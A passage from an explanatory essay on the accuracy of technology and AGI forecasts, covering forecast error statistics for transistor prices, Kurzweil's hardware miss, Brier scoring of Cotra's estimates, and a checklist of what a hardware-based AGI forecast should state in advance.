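**0.24 × √[36 ÷ 34 × (20 + 400 ÷ 37)] ≈ 1.37**

An error of 1.37 in the logarithm is a factor of 3.9 in cost. Because the logarithm falls by 0.50 a year, it shifts the date at which transistors reach a given price by about 2.7 years. The table applies the same formula to shorter records and horizons:

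| Yearly changes in the record | Years ahead | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 10 | 2.4-fold | 1.8 years |
| 37 | 20 | 3.9-fold | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 10 | 6.4-fold | 3.7 years |
| 5 | 20 | 30-fold | 6.8 years |

The errors in the study were about 1.4 times as large as this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this, and the corrected model matched the errors well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead. It also fits the scores above, where most hardware dates were right to within a decade.

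Kurzweil's forecast fell short by a factor of 30 to 230, which is too large a miss for ordinary bad luck. A 15-year forecast of transistor prices is typically off by a factor of about three. In natural logarithms, that typical error is 1.1 and Kurzweil's is 3.4 to 5.4, or three to five times as large. Transistor prices are only a stand-in for the price of computing, but a gap of this size suggests that his growth rate, which assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, was wrong.

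The method probably makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be slower than predicted at horizons beyond eleven years, although few records were long enough to test this.

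Forecasters sometimes compare Moore's law, which relates cost to time, with Wright's law, which relates cost to total units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Getting the same forecast from both therefore adds little assurance.

Epoch AI used the same kind of test for trends in AI ability. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. For the three measures that accelerated, a pair of straight lines did best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data cannot yet distinguish a one-time change in training methods from the hyperbolic growth that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky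 described.

### Limits of the record

Such tests need many forecasts with known results, and AGI forecasts have almost none. Forecasts stated as probabilities make better use of the few results that will come in. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030, and in 2022 raised that to 15%. If it arrives by then, the forecasts score 0.85 and 0.72, and if it does not, they score 0.006 and 0.023. One event cannot show which forecast was more reasonable, since events with an 8% chance sometimes happen.

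Some predictions are too vague to score. In 1977 John McCarthy expected AI to take "five to 500 years", which was honest about his uncertainty but almost impossible to refute. A bet Kurzweil made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor is much easier to score. Its rules for the 2029 Turing test require a panel of judges and two-hour interviews, so results from five-minute tests do not settle it.

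Even a precise number needs a stated baseline. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is the plausible cause. The company wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. But she says METR's doubling is relative to the previous twelve months, while Mowshowitz gives a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already speeding up before October 2025, the choice of baseline would change the measured speedup.

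The scores in the table also depend on which forecasts it includes. The table covers famous people, and the scores would look worse if it included Moravec's 1976 forecast of affordable brain-level computing within ten years. The rows are also not independent, since Legg formed his view after reading Kurzweil.

A forecast can also get the date right for the wrong reasons. If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will look like the best forecaster in the table, although his hardware prediction failed and he expected the software to come from scanning the brain. Moravec will be right about the decade, but he expected progress to depend on the power of $1,000 computers, while the leading models of 2026 came from data centres that cost billions. Cotra's date will be about twenty years too late, although she had the best forecast of training compute. The accuracy of these underlying predictions is a better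 guide to whom to trust about the following decade than the accuracy of the final date.

### What a forecast should state in advance

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 is a good small example because she also gave a range, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Later reports of tasks lasting a working week put the result near the top of that range. METR had added new and longer tasks by then, so even this forecast would have been easier to score if she had named a version of the test.

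A hardware-based forecast of AGI needs more than this because it has more steps. Before the results are in, the forecaster should state:

1. **The hardware.** This means the quantity, the number format, the currency year and whose machine counts, such as 16-bit FLOP in the largest single training run.
2. **The growth rate.** It should come with a range for each year, based on how far similar forecasts have missed in the past.
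3. **The requirement.** The forecaster should say how much compute the ability needs, and how much would have to fail before they gave up the estimate.
4. **The software.** They should say how fast they expect algorithms to improve and how they will measure it.
5. **The target.** A named set of tasks needs judges, a human comparison group, a success rate and a limit on cost.
6. **The probabilities.** Several dates are better than one, and some should be close enough to check within a year or two.
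7. **The exceptions.** A war, a ban or a deliberate pause may void the forecast, but only if the forecaster listed it beforehand.

When a forecast is split into separate predictions, a miss can show which step was wrong. Suppose a forecaster expects that by 2030 someone will carry out a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, that algorithms will have provided a tenfold gain, and that the resulting model will be able to do most office jobs. If nobody carries out the run, the hardware forecast was wrong. If someone does but the algorithms have improved only threefold, the software forecast was wrong. If both arrive on schedule and the model still cannot do the jobs, the forecaster underestimated what the jobs require.
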